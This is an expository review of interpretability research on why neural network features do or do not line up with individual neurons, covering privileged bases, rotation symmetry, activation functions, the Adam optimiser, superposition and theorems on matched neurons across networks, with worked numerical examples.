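# Why neural network features point in the directions they do: rival hypotheses and the evidence

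## Activations, directions and why a coordinate axis might be special

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Training adjusts the weights, which are the numbers inside the layers, until the outputs are good enough. Researchers try to learn how a trained network works by finding out what the numbers in the intermediate lists stand for.

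Sometimes a single unit's activation tracks a property that a person can name. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) points to units in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, that respond to curves. Other units respond to several unrelated things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey et al., 2022) shows a unit deeper in the same classifier that seems to respond to both dog noses and metal poles. In many such cases, the network still represents the nameable property, but recovering it takes a weighted sum of many units. It is an open question why some properties are represented by one unit and others by many. There are several competing answers, all of which rely on a small amount of geometry.

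### Reading a feature off a direction

A layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, usually adds a constant to each result, and passes each result through a simple function called the activation function. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each row of the matrix, together with its constant and the activation function, makes up one neuron, whose output is called its activation. The activations of a layer with n neurons form a vector with n coordinates, so each input to the network becomes a point in an n-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space. Each coordinate axis of this space corresponds to one neuron, so moving along the first axis changes only the first neuron's activation. Together, these axes form the neuron basis, which *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022)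 calls the "activation basis".

Take a layer with two neurons, no constants and, for now, no activation function. The first neuron has weights (1, −1) and the second (0, 2). For the input x = (2, 1), the first neuron gives 1·2 − 1·1 = 1 and the second gives 0·2 + 2·1 = 2, so the activation vector is h = (1, 2).

Now suppose that the layer represents two properties of an object in a picture, its redness and roundness. Redness lies along the direction r = (0.8, 0.6) and roundness along s = (−0.6, 0.8). Both directions have length 1, and they are perpendicular. An object with redness 2 and roundness 1 produces 2r + 1s = (1, 2), the vector above. We can recover the redness by taking the dot product of this vector with r, which means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. This gives 0.8·1 + 0.6·2 = 2. The dot product with s gives the roundness, −0.6·1 + 0.8·2 = 1.

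You can't determine an object's redness or roundness from either neuron alone. The first neuron's activation is 0.8 times the redness minus 0.6 times the roundness, so it is zero both for an object with redness 3 and roundness 4 and for an object with neither property. Each neuron in the next layer begins by taking the dot product of these activations with its weights, so a neuron with weights (0.8, 0.6) recovers redness in a single step. This easy access to directions is one of the main reasons Elhage and colleagues give for expecting networks to store features as directions. They also cite a well-known result on word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in a language model. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

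A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, but researchers disagree on which properties qualify. If any function of the input counts, then "cat plus car" is as good a feature as "cat", every direction carries a feature, and there is nothing left to explain about axes. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, prefers to call features the independent units into which a representation decomposes. Elhage and colleagues instead define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, which they concede is slightly circular. The circularity is a more serious problem when asking why features line up with neurons, because the definition already assumes that they do.

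Directions may also describe features incompletely. Black and colleagues scaled up the activations of one InceptionV1 layer for a picture of a cougar. The vector's direction stayed the same, but the network's classification changed to cheetah because the larger activations pushed later neurons across their thresholds. A direction seems to keep its meaning only within some range of vector lengths. Black and colleagues still think the directions view is a substantial part of the truth, and most researchers studying axes assume it.

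### Why no axis is special in a linear layer

A second layer with a single output and weights (3, 1) turns h = (1, 2) into 3·1 + 1·2 = 5. If W₁ is the first layer's weights and W₂ the second's, the whole network is f(x) = W₂W₁x.

Let O be any orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation of the space, possibly combined with a mirror reflection. Its inverse O⁻¹ undoes it, so inserting the pair between the two layers changes nothing:

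f(x) = W₂W₁x = (W₂O⁻¹)(OW₁)x

The right-hand side is a different network, with first-layer weights OW₁, second-layer weights W₂O⁻¹, and activation vectors that are rotated copies of the original ones. For a rotation by 45 degrees, which sends (a, b) to ((a − b)/√2, (a + b)/√2), the numbers to two decimals are as follows.

| | Original network | Rotated network |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the first neuron | (1, −1) | (0.71, −2.12) |
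| Weights of the second neuron | (0, 2) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Activations for x = (2, 1) | (1, 2) | (−0.71, 2.12) |
| Weights of the output | (3, 1) | (1.41, 2.83) |
| Output | 3 + 2 = 5 | −1 + 6 = 5 |

The rotation also moves the redness direction to (0.14, 0.99), and its dot product with the new activation vector is still 2. Rotation preserves the distances and angles between activation vectors but changes their individual coordinates, which are what a researcher sees when looking at one neuron at a time.

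A turn of about 37 degrees in the opposite direction would put redness on the first axis and roundness on the second. The activation vector would then be (2, 1), and each neuron would represent one feature. But this network computes the same function as the other two, so a training objective that depends only on the outputs has the same value for all three. If the features of a purely linear network lined up with its neurons, the cause would have to be something other than the function it computes, such as the starting weights or the procedure that updates them.

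Elhage and colleagues make the same argument for word embeddings but allow any invertible matrix M, provided the following weights absorb M⁻¹. Rotations are the special case that preserves lengths and angles. Preserving length matters in practice because many networks rescale their activation vectors by length, and a general M would disrupt that step.

### What an elementwise function changes

Adding a ReLU between the two layers makes the two networks give different outputs. In the original network, the ReLU leaves (1, 2) unchanged, so the output is still 5. In the rotated network, it turns (−0.71, 2.12) into (0, 2.12), so the output becomes 2.83 · 2.12 = 6.

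The order of operations changes the result. Rotating h and then applying ReLU gives (0, 2.12), while applying ReLU and then rotating gives (−0.71, 2.12). An operation g is equivariant under rotation if the order never matters, meaning g(Ov) = O g(v) for every vector v and every rotation O. Multiplication by a number is equivariant, but ReLU is not, because the equation fails for h under this rotation.

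The failure occurs because ReLU acts on each coordinate separately: σ(v₁, …, vₙ) = (σ(v₁), …, σ(vₙ)). Most activation functions in use, including tanh, also work this way. They do commute with a reordering of the coordinates, which *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) uses in a proof about disguising a transformer's internal vectors. But reordering only renames the neurons and doesn't move any axis to a direction between two others.

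The algebra alone doesn't show how much this matters for a given network. ReLU left (1, 2) unchanged, and if we rotated that input slightly, keeping both coordinates positive, the result would be the same whether we applied ReLU before or after the rotation. ReLU singles out the axes only when some neuron falls below its threshold, and how often that happens depends on the weights and the data.

### Privileged bases

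A privileged basis is a set of directions that some part of a network, or of its training, treats differently from other directions. The term comes from interpretability research at the AI company Anthropic. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) used it for cases where some aspect of the architecture, such as ReLU, encourages features to align with the coordinate axes. Elhage and colleagues (2022) gave a more careful definition, in which something about the architecture, such as an activation function, "breaks the symmetry" and makes the basis directions special, *potentially* encouraging features to align with them. They reserve the word "neuron" for these axes, because without a privileged basis there is no reason to look at one axis rather than any other direction.

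Olah uses an analogy with computer memory to explain why features might align with the axes that an activation function treats specially. Processors have instructions that act on whole bytes, so programmers and compilers tend to keep one item per byte instead of scattering its bits across memory. Similarly, an activation function acts on whole neurons, so it may be more efficient to keep one feature per neuron. The analogy offers an intuition about efficiency but does not prove that features will align this way.

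Elhage and colleagues warn that a privileged basis "doesn't guarantee that features will be basis-aligned". It is only the minimum condition for asking whether they are. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review*, note that even a layer with a privileged basis could represent its features as combinations of neurons, as in the redness and roundness example. A network may also represent more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions (superposition), so it cannot give each feature its own neuron. A privileged basis also doesn't have to be the neuron basis. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) treats the coordinate axes as one common instance of a wider concept, because a function that is not elementwise can single out other directions.

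Neuroscience has had a version of this dispute for more than a century. The "neuron doctrine", as *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* recounts it, holds that single cells are the functional units of the nervous system and that each responds to a specific feature of the world. That programme succeeded in early visual cortex and did worse in associative and motor areas. The rival idea is population coding, in which many cells carry information jointly. Cells in the motor cortex are each tuned to a direction of arm movement, but *Toward Reflective Spiking Neural Networks Exploiting Memristive Devices* explains that computing the direction of a monkey's upcoming movement requires pooling many of them. The two descriptions can fit the same recordings. *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex* gives the example of visual cortex,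 where each cell has a bell-shaped response to the orientation of a stimulus and the responses of all the cells together trace a ring in the space of population activity. Rotating that space would leave the ring intact but alter every cell's response curve, so the ring alone cannot show whether the individual cells matter. *Cellular computation and cognition* argues that they do, and that they carry far more of the computation and memory than standard network models allow. *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience* describes the field as still divided.

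### Two places in a transformer

The transformer, the architecture behind current large language models, contains both kinds of space. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Attention blocks, which move information between tokens, alternate with feed-forward blocks, or MLPs. Each block applies a linear map to the stream, does its computation, and adds the result back through another linear map. Each MLP contains a layer of neurons with an elementwise activation function, and this layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. No activation function acts on the residual stream itself.

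On this basis, Elhage and colleagues concluded in 2021 that MLP activations have a privileged basis and the residual stream does not. The stream feeds straight into the MLP's nonlinearity, but it can still be rotated if the MLP's weights are adjusted to match, as Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026) explain in *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*. The block computes F(x) = W_out σ(W_in x), where x is the stream's vector and σ is the nonlinearity. If we rotate the stream, so that x becomes Qx, we can replace W_in with W_in Q⁻¹ and W_out with QW_out. The input to the nonlinearity is then W_in Q⁻¹Qx = W_in x, as before. Because the rotation cancels before σ is applied, σ doesn't have to be equivariant. The block then adds QF(x) to Qx, which gives the original sum, rotated.

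Normalisation, which rescales the stream's vector before each block uses it, is a complication. RMSNorm divides the vector by a measure of its length. Rotation doesn't change that length, so RMSNorm is equivariant under rotation once its learned scale for each coordinate is absorbed into the next weight matrix. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. Thrash and colleagues point out that a LayerNorm transformer can be rewritten as an equivalent one with RMSNorm, so the exception is small.

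*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) uses this freedom to make the activations of Llama-2 models easier to store in four bits per number. It rotates the residual stream by folding an orthogonal matrix into the weights, which leaves the models' outputs unchanged. The MLP neurons can't be rotated this way, because the nonlinearity and the coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication of two vectors in Llama-2's MLPs both tie the computation to the neuron basis. QuaRot instead adds a rotation after the nonlinearity while the model runs, and undoes it in the next weight matrix.

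Given this architecture, we would expect interpretable neurons in the MLP, or at least the possibility of them, and nothing special along the coordinate axes of the residual stream. Trained models don't match either expectation well. Elhage and colleagues reported in 2021 that they found MLP neurons hard to interpret, except for some very early in the network that respond to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings.

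The residual stream presents the opposite problem, because its architecture gives little reason to expect special axes but some appear anyway. In a space without special axes, a large feature should spread over all d coordinates and contribute about 1/√d of its size to each, or about 3 per cent in a stream with 1,280 dimensions. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) examined a 200-million-parameter transformer of that width and found that 20 to 60 coordinates in a typical layer reached extreme values. Replacing LayerNorm with a rotation-equivariant version did not remove them. When they randomly rotated the modified model, its test loss barely changed from about 3.02. The trained network therefore works equally well in any orientation, but training had still left it in a particular one. They tentatively attributed this to the optimiser,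 Adam.

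## The rival hypotheses and what each predicts

Adam might explain why the residual stream has special axes, but it doesn't explain why MLP neurons are so often hard to interpret, even though their activation function singles out their axes. Researchers have proposed seven influences on the directions of features, and several could act in the same network.

### Seven explanations

The simplest view is that feature directions have no fixed relation to the axes. On this view, the network depends on the distances and angles between activation vectors, which rotation preserves. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) explains polysemantic neurons this way, citing a neuron in the image classifier ResNet50 that responds to both lipstick and wild boars. It attributes such mixtures to how easily linear algebra allows a change of basis. *Soft Matching Distance*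 (Khosla and Williams, 2023) summarises this position as "geometry is all you need" and contrasts it with the view that the responses of single units matter.

Another possibility is that the activation function causes features to align with neurons. Elhage and colleagues gave a cautious version of this hypothesis in their definition of a privileged basis, and *The Spotlight Resonance Method* argues for a stronger one. A network needs its nonlinearity to compute anything a linear map can't, so training should move activation vectors towards the axes that the nonlinearity singles out, or away from them. On this account, a function that singled out other directions would move activations towards those instead.

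The optimiser updates the weights using the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each weight increases. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes every weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam also divides each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, so weights with small gradients move about as far as weights with large ones. Suppose an MLP neuron writes to two coordinates of the residual stream, and the gradient for those two weights is (1, 3). Ignoring sign and step size, SGD moves them by (1, 3), while Adam's first step moves them by (1, 1).

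If we rotate the stream by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (−1.41, 2.83) and Adam's first step becomes (−1, 1), which is (0, 1.41) in the original coordinates. Adam moves the network in a different direction only because the axes turned, whereas SGD's step, converted back, is still (1, 3). Elhage and colleagues came to suspect Adam in 2023 by ruling out other causes. Caples and Neuhaus (2024) then tested the idea directly in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* by training the same model with SGD.

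Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, sorts other optimisers by the same property. Gradient descent with momentum, Muon and Shampoo are equivariant under rotation, while RMSProp, Lion and Adafactor are not. If the optimiser hypothesis is right, a residual stream trained with Muon should have no more special axes than one trained with SGD. An optimiser whose path depends on the axes needn't align features with them, so the hypothesis still has to explain why the features align. Caples and Neuhaus list the exact mechanism as an open question.

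Elhage and colleagues proposed superposition in 2022 to explain why features often fail to line up with neurons. A space with n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A network can use these to represent more features than it has neurons, in which case no activation function or optimiser can put every feature on its own neuron. The drawback is interference, in which one active feature looks like weak activity in others. Interference does little harm when features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs, because few features are then active together. A nonlinearity can also filter out small amounts of interference.

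The difficulty of the task may also matter. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) formalises Cao and Yamins's idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so networks that solve them resemble each other more. It measures difficulty by m, the smallest number of neurons in a layer whose nonlinearity a network must use to solve the task. A ReLU neuron's nonlinearity counts as used if the data take the neuron across its threshold and the next layer uses its output. Suppose two networks solve the task, and a linear map plus a constant converts the activations of one into those of the other, both at this layer and at the next. Then at least a fraction m/d of the first network's neurons have a counterpart in the second, where d is the width of the layer. If the task needs 300 neurons, this guarantees matches for three quarters of a layer of 400, but only a tenth of a layer of 3,000.

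Labels and data may also set feature directions. The last layer of a classifier scores each class by taking the dot product of the activation vector and that class's weight vector. Training therefore pushes the activations for cats towards the "cat" weights and away from the weights of classes that the network confuses with it. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* lists the structure of the output layer among the possible sources of a privileged basis. For language models, *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) proposes that the model's prediction defines a special direction in the residual stream, which depends on the content of the text. Such influences can explain the angles between features, but they less easily explain why a feature would align with a single neuron, because rotating the activations and the class weights together leaves every score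 unchanged.

Finally, *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, by Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, proposes that features may share neurons by accident. Weights are random at the start of training, so the same neuron may happen to respond most strongly to two unrelated features. If training also encourages sparse activations, for example through a penalty on their total size, each feature tends to concentrate on the neuron that responded to it most strongly at the start, and one neuron can end up representing both. With n features and m neurons, any two features have a 1 in m chance of starting on the same neuron, so we would expect about n²/(2m) such pairs. For 100 features and 1,000 neurons, that is about five pairs, even though the layer has ten neurons for every feature, but some of these pairs may separate during training.

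### Three meanings of "aligned"

Researchers use "aligned with the axes" for three different findings.

- **Clustering:** activation vectors lie close to an axis more often than chance would predict. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* measures this by sweeping a cone through activation space and counting the vectors inside it.
- **Content:** an axis carries an interpretable feature. Elhage and colleagues call a representation basis-aligned if every feature's direction has exactly one nonzero coordinate, and partially basis-aligned if each direction has only a few.
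- **Recurrence:** the same axis appears in independently trained networks. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, asked whether such networks learn individually similar neurons, or only groups of neurons that span similar spaces.

Activation vectors can cluster along the neuron axes even when the neurons aren't interpretable. Suppose a layer with two neurons produces (5, 0) for cats and for tax forms, and (0, 5) for dogs and for trains. Every vector lies on an axis, but each neuron responds to two unrelated things. Neurons can also be interpretable without the vectors clustering along their axes. If one neuron tracks redness and the other roundness, and most objects have some of each, the vectors fill the space between the axes.

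Axes can also recur across training runs without matching the features a researcher has in mind. A network that multiplies two numbers x and y could use the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, with some neurons responding to x + y and others to x − y. If every training run produced this solution, the neurons would match across networks, but someone looking for a neuron that tracks x would find only mixtures of x and y. Conversely, interpretable axes may not recur. For example, one image classifier might have clean neurons for fur and wheels while another has clean neurons for stripes and corners.

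The extreme coordinates that Elhage and colleagues found in the residual stream therefore show that activation vectors lean towards certain axes, but they don't show what those axes represent. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) test recurrence and content separately, and point out that a special axis doesn't have to be monosemantic. A neuron can carry more information about a feature than a random direction does and still respond to several other features.

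### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Superposition produces polysemantic neurons, but they can also arise when a layer has enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Suppose a layer with two neurons represents dog noses and metal poles along the directions used earlier for redness and roundness, (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). Before any activation function, the second neuron's activation is 0.6 times the strength of the dog nose plus 0.8 times the strength of the pole. The pictures that activate it most would include both dog noses and poles.

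This layer has as many neurons as features, and the two directions are perpendicular, so the features don't interfere. As with redness and roundness, a rotation would give each feature its own neuron.

If the layer has to represent a third feature, the best it can do is spread the three directions evenly around the circle, for instance (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Any two of these have a dot product of −0.5, so when only the first feature is present, at strength 5, the other two each give a reading of −2.5. A ReLU would set those readings to zero. But if the second and third features are both present at strength 5, their vectors add up to (−5, 0), and each of the two gives a reading of 2.5, half its true strength. This is superposition, and no rotation can fix it, because there are three features and only two axes.

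Both layers contain polysemantic neurons, so finding one doesn't tell us which kind of layer it is in. Elhage and colleagues distinguish features that *don't* align with neurons from features that *can't*. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) also names rotated features as a separate cause of polysemanticity, but sets it aside to study superposition. In a layer with an elementwise activation function, the rotation explanation must also account for why features stay off the axes despite the incentive to align. The incentive may be weak if two features rarely occur together, because the network then gains little from handling the combination correctly.

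The accidental sharing that Lecomte and colleagues describe can also produce polysemantic neurons in a layer with enough neurons for every feature. A neuron may also look polysemantic because the researcher has counted one feature as two. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, consider a neuron that activates for "bank" both as a lender and as a riverside. The usual measures would count this as two concepts sharing a neuron, but the neuron may represent the word itself. In models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, they found that the same word with different meanings consistently produced more overlap than different words with the same meaning.

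Evidence for superposition therefore has to come from the geometry, not from a list of what each neuron responds to. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), researchers should show that the feature directions are not perpendicular and that a stated method can still recover the features. Recovering more features than the layer has neurons would establish the stronger claim that the layer represents more features than its width.

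### Telling the explanations apart

Changing one part of training at a time can separate some of the hypotheses. The rotation test inserts a fixed rotation between a layer's weights and its activation function, so that Adam works in one set of coordinates and the activation function in another. Elhage and colleagues used a version of this test in 2023 to separate the coordinates of the residual stream from those of the weights that read from it and write to it. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) instead leaves the network unchanged and computes Adam's running averages in rotated coordinates. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) uses a looser test, rotating the weights and measuring how well Adam trains. A change in performance confirms that Adam depends on the axes, but doesn't show which directions the features point in.

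The proponents derived some of the predictions below, and the rest follow from the mechanisms they propose. Each column assumes only one mechanism operates. "Sharing" means several features use the same neuron, "matches" are neurons with a counterpart in another network, and a dash means no predicted change.

| Test | Arbitrary directions | Activation function | Optimiser | Superposition | Hard task | Labels and data | Accident |
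|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate the weights' coordinates before training | – | Features stay on neurons | Features follow the weights' coordinates | – | Matches stay on neurons | – | – |
| Use an activation function with other special directions | – | Features follow the new directions | – | – | Matches follow the new directions | – | Depends on what favours sparse activations |
| Replace Adam with SGD | – | – | Alignment disappears | – | – | – | – |
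| Widen the layer | – | – | – | Sharing stops once there are enough neurons | Smaller guaranteed fraction of matches | – | Less sharing, but some remains |
| Make features sparser | – | – | – | More sharing | – | Angles may change | Sharing costs less, so more may persist |
| Retrain from another seed | No matching axes | Features on neurons again | Special axes again | Sharing again | Same neurons in another order | Same angles between features | Different features share |
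| Compare MLP neurons with the residual stream | Neither is special | Only MLP neurons are special | Both can be special | Sharing possible in both | Matches in the MLP only | Same influence on both | Sharing wherever axes are special |

The activation-function and hard-task hypotheses are hard to separate. Both predict special axes in the MLP and none in the residual stream, because Yamins and Nayebi's argument relies on an elementwise nonlinearity. Yamins and Nayebi do find a counterpart to these axes in attention blocks, where whole heads (the block's parallel units) can match across networks even though their internal coordinates remain free. To separate the two hypotheses, researchers would have to vary task difficulty while keeping the architecture fixed. If the activation function alone is enough, features should align with individual neurons on easy tasks too.

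Superposition and accident both predict more sharing in narrow layers and when features are sparse. Their predictions differ only when neurons outnumber features. Superposition then gives no reason for sharing, but accidental sharing should continue, falling in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of neurons. This is a clean test in a toy model, where the experimenter chooses the number of features, but not in a language model, where that number is unknown.

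Replacing Adam with SGD is also a limited test. If the special axes disappear, the result supports the optimiser hypothesis, but it also fits the view that directions are arbitrary when nothing singles out the axes. SGD treats all directions in the residual stream alike, so it doesn't push features away from the axes, and a random starting point is very unlikely to put them there. In the discussion of Caples and Neuhaus's post, one reply guesses that a network switched from Adam to SGD partway through training would keep its special axes.

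Some measurements can hide these differences completely. Khosla and Williams note that the most popular ways of comparing two networks give the same score no matter how their activations are rotated. A researcher who uses only these measures can't distinguish a network with one feature per neuron from a rotated copy in which every neuron mixes several features.

Most of the hypotheses can be true together. Elhage and colleagues describe privileged bases and superposition as "countervailing forces", because a privileged basis encourages features to align with neurons while superposition pushes them out of alignment. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* suggests that the activation function, the optimiser and other parts of training may each favour a different basis, and that interference between them could explain why alignment is often imperfect.

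de Varda and colleagues suggest how three of the mechanisms might combine in the residual stream. Hard tasks and elementwise nonlinearities would lead different networks to develop similar MLP neurons. Adam scales each weight's update separately, including the weights through which those neurons write to the stream. If a coordinate of the stream came to receive most of its input from a few MLP neurons, it would inherit what they respond to. Special axes would then recur in the stream, although Yamins and Nayebi's theory alone doesn't predict any there. The only view that this account rules out is the strongest form of the first hypothesis, that no axis anywhere in a network is special.

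## What can be proved about activation functions and axes

In a linear network, the next layer's weights can undo any rotation of the activations, so the function the network computes doesn't determine the directions of its features. An elementwise activation function removes most of this freedom, and we can work out exactly how much remains for each activation function.

### Coordinate changes that leave the output alone

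A network with one hidden layer computes a sum with one term per neuron, a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂·x + b₂) + …, where neuron j has incoming weights wⱼ, bias bⱼ and outgoing weights aⱼ. The order of the terms doesn't affect the sum, so we can renumber the neurons whatever the activation function σ is.

Some activation functions allow further changes to the weights that leave the network's output the same. ReLU satisfies σ(αz) = ασ(z) for every positive α, so we can double a neuron's incoming weights and constant if we halve its outgoing weights. In the earlier two-neuron network, the first neuron had incoming weights (1, −1) and outgoing weight 3, and it contributed 3 to the output for x = (2, 1). With incoming weights (2, −2) and outgoing weight 1.5, it still contributes 3. For tanh, flipping the sign of the input flips the sign of the output, so we can flip the signs of a neuron's incoming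 weights, constant and outgoing weights together. *Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (2024) shows that the sine function permits the same changes as tanh.

*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* covers all these cases with one condition. A change of coordinates A is permitted if some invertible matrix B satisfies σ(Av) = Bσ(v) for every vector v, because the next layer can then absorb B⁻¹. The matrices that meet this condition form the function's "intertwiner group". *Relative Representations* (2024) recounts that, for ReLU, GELU and the logistic function, every such matrix reorders the coordinates and scales each one separately. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) adds that, for GELU, SiLU and the logistic function, the only possible scaling factor is 1.

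| Function between the layers | Permitted changes of coordinates |
|---|---|
| None (linear layer) | Any invertible matrix, including every rotation |
| Any elementwise function | Reordering the neurons |
| GELU, SiLU, logistic | Reordering only |
| tanh, sine | Reordering and flipping signs |
| ReLU, leaky ReLU | Reordering and rescaling by positive numbers |

A short argument shows why ReLU rules out mixing. Suppose the first row of A is (a, b), so the first coordinate of ReLU(Av) is ReLU(av₁ + bv₂). ReLU turns (−1, 0) into (0, 0), and B sends (0, 0) to itself, so ReLU(−a) must be zero and a can't be negative. The same goes for b. ReLU also turns (1, −t) into (1, 0) for every t ≥ 0, so ReLU(a − tb) must have the same value for all these t. That value is a when t = 0, but if b is positive, it is zero once t is large enough, so either a or b must be zero. Each row has a single positive entry,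 and each new coordinate is a rescaled copy of one old coordinate.

A rotation of 100 coordinates has 4,950 free angles, but ReLU permits no change of coordinates that would move an axis to a direction between two others. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* proves that the permitted changes are exactly the invertible matrices that send the set of positive half-axes to itself, so we could recover the neuron basis from those matrices alone.

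These results require σ(Av) = Bσ(v) for every vector v. ReLU singles out the axes only where the data push neurons below their thresholds, so a trained network may have more freedom than the table shows.

### From affine agreement to matched neurons

Yamins and Nayebi allow for this in *Contravariance Theory* by counting only neurons whose nonlinearity matters for the task. They compare two networks, A and B, using the weighted sums that a layer's neurons compute before applying the activation function. For an input x, these sums are z_A(x) and z_B(x).

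The networks are *weakly aligned* at that layer if a one-to-one affine map E (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) turns z_A(x) into z_B(x) for every input in the task. A network and a rotated copy of it are weakly aligned. *Strong alignment* requires E to map each coordinate of z_A to a different coordinate of z_B, changing only its scale. AxisAlign is the fraction of A's coordinates that E maps this way.

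As before, a ReLU neuron counts as used if the data take it across its threshold and the next layer uses its output. The proof also requires that no two used neurons in a layer switch on at the same boundary. The difficulty measure m depends on how low the loss must be, so Yamins and Nayebi write m(ε) for the number of used neurons needed to reach loss ε. Lowering ε never reduces m(ε).

Theorem 1, the source of the m/d guarantee described earlier, assumes weak alignment at two adjacent layers. Every used neuron in the earlier layer of A then has its own partner in B. A network that reaches loss ε has at least m(ε) used neurons, so for a layer of width d,

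AxisAlign ≥ m(ε)/d.

We can see why with two neurons. Let A's weighted sums be z₁ and z₂, and let its next layer compute 3·ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂). Let B's weighted sums be the same vector rotated by 45 degrees, (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and (z₁ + z₂)/√2, so the two networks are weakly aligned at this layer. If z₂ is fixed at 1, then as z₁ rises from −0.5 to 0.5, A's output stays at 1 until z₁ reaches zero and then increases with slope 3. Over that range, B's first sum is always negative and its second always positive, so B's output follows a straight line whatever its outgoing weights are.

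Weak alignment at the next layer would require B's output to equal c times A's output plus a constant, with c not zero. That expression has a kink at z₁ = 0, where its slope changes by 3c, because an invertible affine map can't remove the kink in A's output. B's output can have this kink only if one of B's neurons switches exactly where z₁ = 0, and that neuron's weighted sum must be a multiple of z₁. The general proof applies this argument to each used neuron in turn.

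This result qualifies the earlier warning about measures that ignore rotation, because near-perfect affine agreement both before and after a nonlinearity does carry information about the axes.

In the theorem, the nonlinearity and the two affine agreements produce the matches. Task difficulty enters only in the last step of the argument, where it sets a minimum on how many matches there are. Two networks that solved an easy task but happened to use all their neurons would match just as completely. Yamins and Nayebi therefore overstate the role of difficulty when they take the theorem to mean that "hard tasks cause privileged axes".

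Real networks never agree exactly, so Yamins and Nayebi also prove an approximate version. Let δ combine the average mismatches at the two layers, with the first multiplied by the size of B's next-layer weights. The fraction of neurons that match to a chosen accuracy is at least m(ε)/d − δ²/(κ²d), where κ is a positive constant that depends on the accuracy and the family of networks. They prove that κ exists but don't calculate it, and the bound is sensitive to its value. Suppose d = 400, m(ε) = 300 and δ = 0.1. If κ is 0.01, the guaranteed fraction is 50 per cent, compared with 75 per cent when δ = 0. If κ is 0.005, the bound is negative, so it doesn't guarantee that any neurons match.

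### Working backwards from the output

Theorem 1 assumes affine agreement between the networks. Yamins and Nayebi's second main result, "zippering", is meant to explain where that agreement comes from. The name refers to a pattern that Thobani and colleagues found in image classifiers similar to AlexNet, trained from different random starting weights. Before each nonlinearity, a linear map converted one network's activations into another's fairly well. The fit was much worse after the nonlinearity, but the next layer's weights restored it.

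The zippering theorem assumes that networks A and B agree, up to an affine map, at the last layer being compared. Each network computes that layer as a weighted sum of the previous layer's neurons, so the two sums must be equal once the map is applied. If each neuron in A creates a kink that no other neuron in its layer creates, the same kink must appear in B's sum, so some neuron in B must produce it. Matching the neurons this way aligns the previous layer, and the argument then repeats one layer further back.

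This step is harder than Theorem 1 because the networks might compute the same sum from different terms. Suppose a neuron in A has the weighted sum x, and the corresponding neuron in B has the sum x when x ≥ −1 and 2x + 1 when x < −1. Both neurons output zero for every negative x and x for every positive x, so later layers receive the same values from both, but no affine map turns one weighted sum into the other.

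Yamins and Nayebi exclude some of these cases by requiring the networks to be *minimal*, which rules out unused and redundant neurons. They prove that the remaining cases occupy a vanishingly small part of the space of possible weights. ChatGPT-5.5-Pro took several hours to find one such case for softplus, a smooth relative of ReLU. It uses networks with 15 parameters and requires one weight to be exactly −1 and two others to be exactly 0. Weights drawn at random would never satisfy these conditions, but trained weights aren't random, and penalties on large weights push them towards zero. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason why training should favour the exceptional cases, but they leave the question open.

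Errors can also grow on the way back through the network. The approximate zippering theorem guarantees that the fraction of matched neurons is at least 1 − e²P/((1 − θ)²d), where e is the mismatch at the last layer, θ is the required accuracy of each match, and P is a product with one factor for each layer crossed. If e = 0.1, θ = 0.9, d = 400 and each layer contributes a factor of 4, the guaranteed fraction is 99 per cent one layer back, 84 per cent three layers back and 36 per cent four layers back. Five layers back, the bound is negative and guarantees nothing. The factors in real networks could be larger or smaller, and nobody has put measured values into the bound.

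### How far the assumptions hold

The bound in Theorem 1 is useful only if m(ε) is a sizeable fraction of the layer's width. Yamins and Nayebi argue that it often is. A network can have far more parameters than it needs and still use most of the neurons in a given layer. Larger language models also reach lower losses, which suggests that they use their extra capacity. But a lower loss after widening a layer shows only that *some* of the new neurons help. Measuring m(ε) would require narrowing or pruning layers and retraining, which Yamins and Nayebi propose as future work.

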